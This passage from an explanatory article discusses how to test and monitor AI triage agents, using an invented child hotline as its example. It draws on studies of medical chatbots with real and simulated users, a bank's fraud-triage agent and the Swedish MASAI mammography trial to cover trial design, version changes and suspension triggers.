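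The reply shows that 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it doesn't show that the tool is safe. In the asthma case without measurements, most answers in every format recommended something less urgent than emergency care. A doctor who checked some of the answers thought less urgent care was appropriate, so the right answer for this case is disputed.

A hotline should test its agent the way it will be used. "Visit today if the child is under two" may be good advice, but the step that turns it into a place in the queue can introduce errors. If the agent will normally ask questions, the test should let it ask them and supply scripted answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, though they did not run such a test themselves.

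### Simulated and real callers

Scripted answers still rest on the assumption that callers will supply the right facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant received a medical scenario and had to decide what care to seek and name the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine.

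When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing care than people without a model, and worse at naming conditions. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with a message that left out important information. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to the model in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

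Simulated callers didn't reveal this problem. When GPT-4o played the participants, it chose the right care 57.3% of the time, and its results for each scenario only weakly predicted real people's. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions, but simulated callers can still be too helpful. In Heerschap and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2, playing the patient, expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies.

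This is a reason for caution about the results of a customer-triage agent at NatWest, a British bank. The agent questions customers who report a problem with a payment, then classifies the case as fraud, a scam or a dispute. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, May 2026) reported tests on about 3,000 cases in which language models imitated real customers, based on old phone transcripts. The best version of the agent was 30.6% more accurate than the bank's existing phone menu. When the bank's own specialists talked to the agent, the average gain was 16.0%. The two tests differed in other ways, but the smaller figure is probably the better guide.

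The bank's agent also scored above 90% on both precision (the share of its hand-offs to staff that were necessary) and recall (the share of necessary hand-offs that it made). The test used fixed trigger phrases for situations such as a customer wanting to end the chat, so it shows that the agent reacts to clear signals, which is easier than recognising a case it is about to get wrong.

Simulated callers are good for finding faults cheaply and for repeating a test after each change. Before an agent talks to the public, though, people who don't know the right answer should try it, including some who speak the service's less common languages.

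### From a shadow run to a trial

Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies with real patients up to November 2025 and found only four. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, and none used a language model. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the 2% figure counted only missed cases that could have led to harm. Combining three of the studies gave a safe-triage rate of 90.8%, but the margin of error, from 32% to 99.5%, is too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

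None of the four studies directly measured harm or compared the tool's accuracy between groups of patients. In one, the researchers could compare the tool's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of 4,456 users. Unless those 126 were a random sample, the result has the same weakness as the hotline's past cases.

A shadow run avoids many of these gaps with little risk. The agent ranks each day's 100 reports, staff work from their usual list, and a panel judges a random sample without seeing either ranking. The operator can check whether the data feeds work and how many cases the agent would escalate in the busiest hour. If the panel finds an urgent report that staff ranked too low, it must tell them at once, even though this slightly changes what the run measures.

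An agent that questions callers is harder to test in a shadow run. It can listen to a call and suggest questions, but nobody hears how the caller would have answered. A shadow run also can't show how reviewers will use the agent's advice. Trials of risk scores and cardiac-arrest alerts produced very different results once people had to act on them, so a limited trial should come next.

In the trial, the hotline should randomly assign whole days, rather than individual reports, to the agent or to staff. If the agent ranked half of a day's reports and staff ranked the other half, the two halves would compete for the same 20 visits. An agent that scored everything too high would get more visits for its half and seem to help, while families in the other half waited. Assigning whole days avoids this because each method allocates all 20 visits on its days. The agent should begin with limited powers,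 such as ranking and upgrading reports, and be allowed to downgrade them on its own only if the results are good.

The trial should measure an outcome that is common enough to detect a change in. Child deaths are too rare for a trial of any practical length. Suppose staff now reach 80% of urgent families the same day and the operator hopes for 85%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that improvement, the trial would need about 900 urgent reports under each method. At 20 urgent reports a day, that would take about 90 days, and somewhat longer because reports from the same day tend to be alike.

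If random assignment is impossible, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest comparing the trend before and after the launch with the trend at similar services that did not introduce an agent. This evidence is weaker because a new manager or a busy winter could coincide with the launch.

### Risk-based routing in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden shows how much evidence it takes to test a rare outcome. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial, AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

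The researchers checked safety before they had the final outcome. They had decided in advance that the AI-supported group must have at least three detected cancers per 1,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that after about 80,000 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women:

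| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a normal result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. Its headline is about fewer missed cancers, a stronger claim than the evidence on interval cancers supports. The trial followed almost 106,000 women for two years but couldn't show whether AI raised or lowered the rate of interval cancers, which could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without AI. The researchers had planned to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they only just did.

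MASAI is good evidence for using risk scores to decide where people should look most carefully. It doesn't support letting an agent close cases, since a radiologist still read every scan. The trial also tested the routing and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. On the hotline, the closest equivalent would be one reviewer reading every report and a second reading those with the highest scores.

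### Monitoring and suspension

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial mammography model. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. If a clinic sent only scans with the top score to two radiologists, a single radiologist would read the scans for 12.9% of these cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer. The newer version did better here, but an operator wouldn't know that without testing it. A hotline should therefore keep a new version in a shadow run until it has passed the same tests as the old one.

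Before launch, the service should decide what will make it suspend the agent. The limits in this table are for the invented hotline, whose agent normally escalates 30% of reports.

| Trigger | Limit | What the agent stops doing |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, a gradual change in the incoming cases | The weekly share of school reports or empty fields leaves its normal range | Acting alone on the affected reports |
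| Change in the escalation rate | The weekly rate falls below 25% or rises above 35% | Acting alone on any report |
| Rise in overrides (reviewers rejecting the agent's proposals) | The rate doubles from its level in the trial | Acting alone on the type of report concerned |
| Misses in the random audit | Seven or more urgent reports in 300 | Downgrading, diverting and closing |
| Change in law or policy | Any change that affects the right answer | Ranking the affected category |

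The limits of 25% and 35% allow for chance variation. With 700 reports a week and a true rate of 30%, the weekly rate would be outside them less than once in 300 weeks. A drop in the rate deserves as much attention as a rise, because it may mean that the agent has become overconfident.

Overrides are also hard to interpret. A rise could come from a worse agent, a new reviewer with different standards or an unannounced change in policy. A fall towards zero might mean that reviewers have stopped checking. The operator can distinguish these causes by asking a panel to judge some of the same cases, but the agent should stop acting alone on those cases while the panel works.

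The audit can take months to detect a rise in the agent's miss rate. If the true rate stays at 1%, the audit will still reach its limit of seven misses by chance in about 3% of months. If the rate doubles to 2%, the audit will reach the limit in only about 39% of months, and if it triples, in about 80%. One serious miss should therefore prompt an immediate search for similar reports, even when the monthly total is low. A larger audit would detect a rise sooner and is probably worth having in the first months after launch.

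Any shift supervisor should be able to suspend the agent without first proving what went wrong. Restarting it should require a written explanation and a new test on the affected cases. Staff also need to be able to work without the agent, which gets harder the longer they rely on it. On two randomly chosen days a month, staff could rank the hotline's reports by hand. This would maintain their skill and let the operator keep comparing results with and without the agent after the trial ends.
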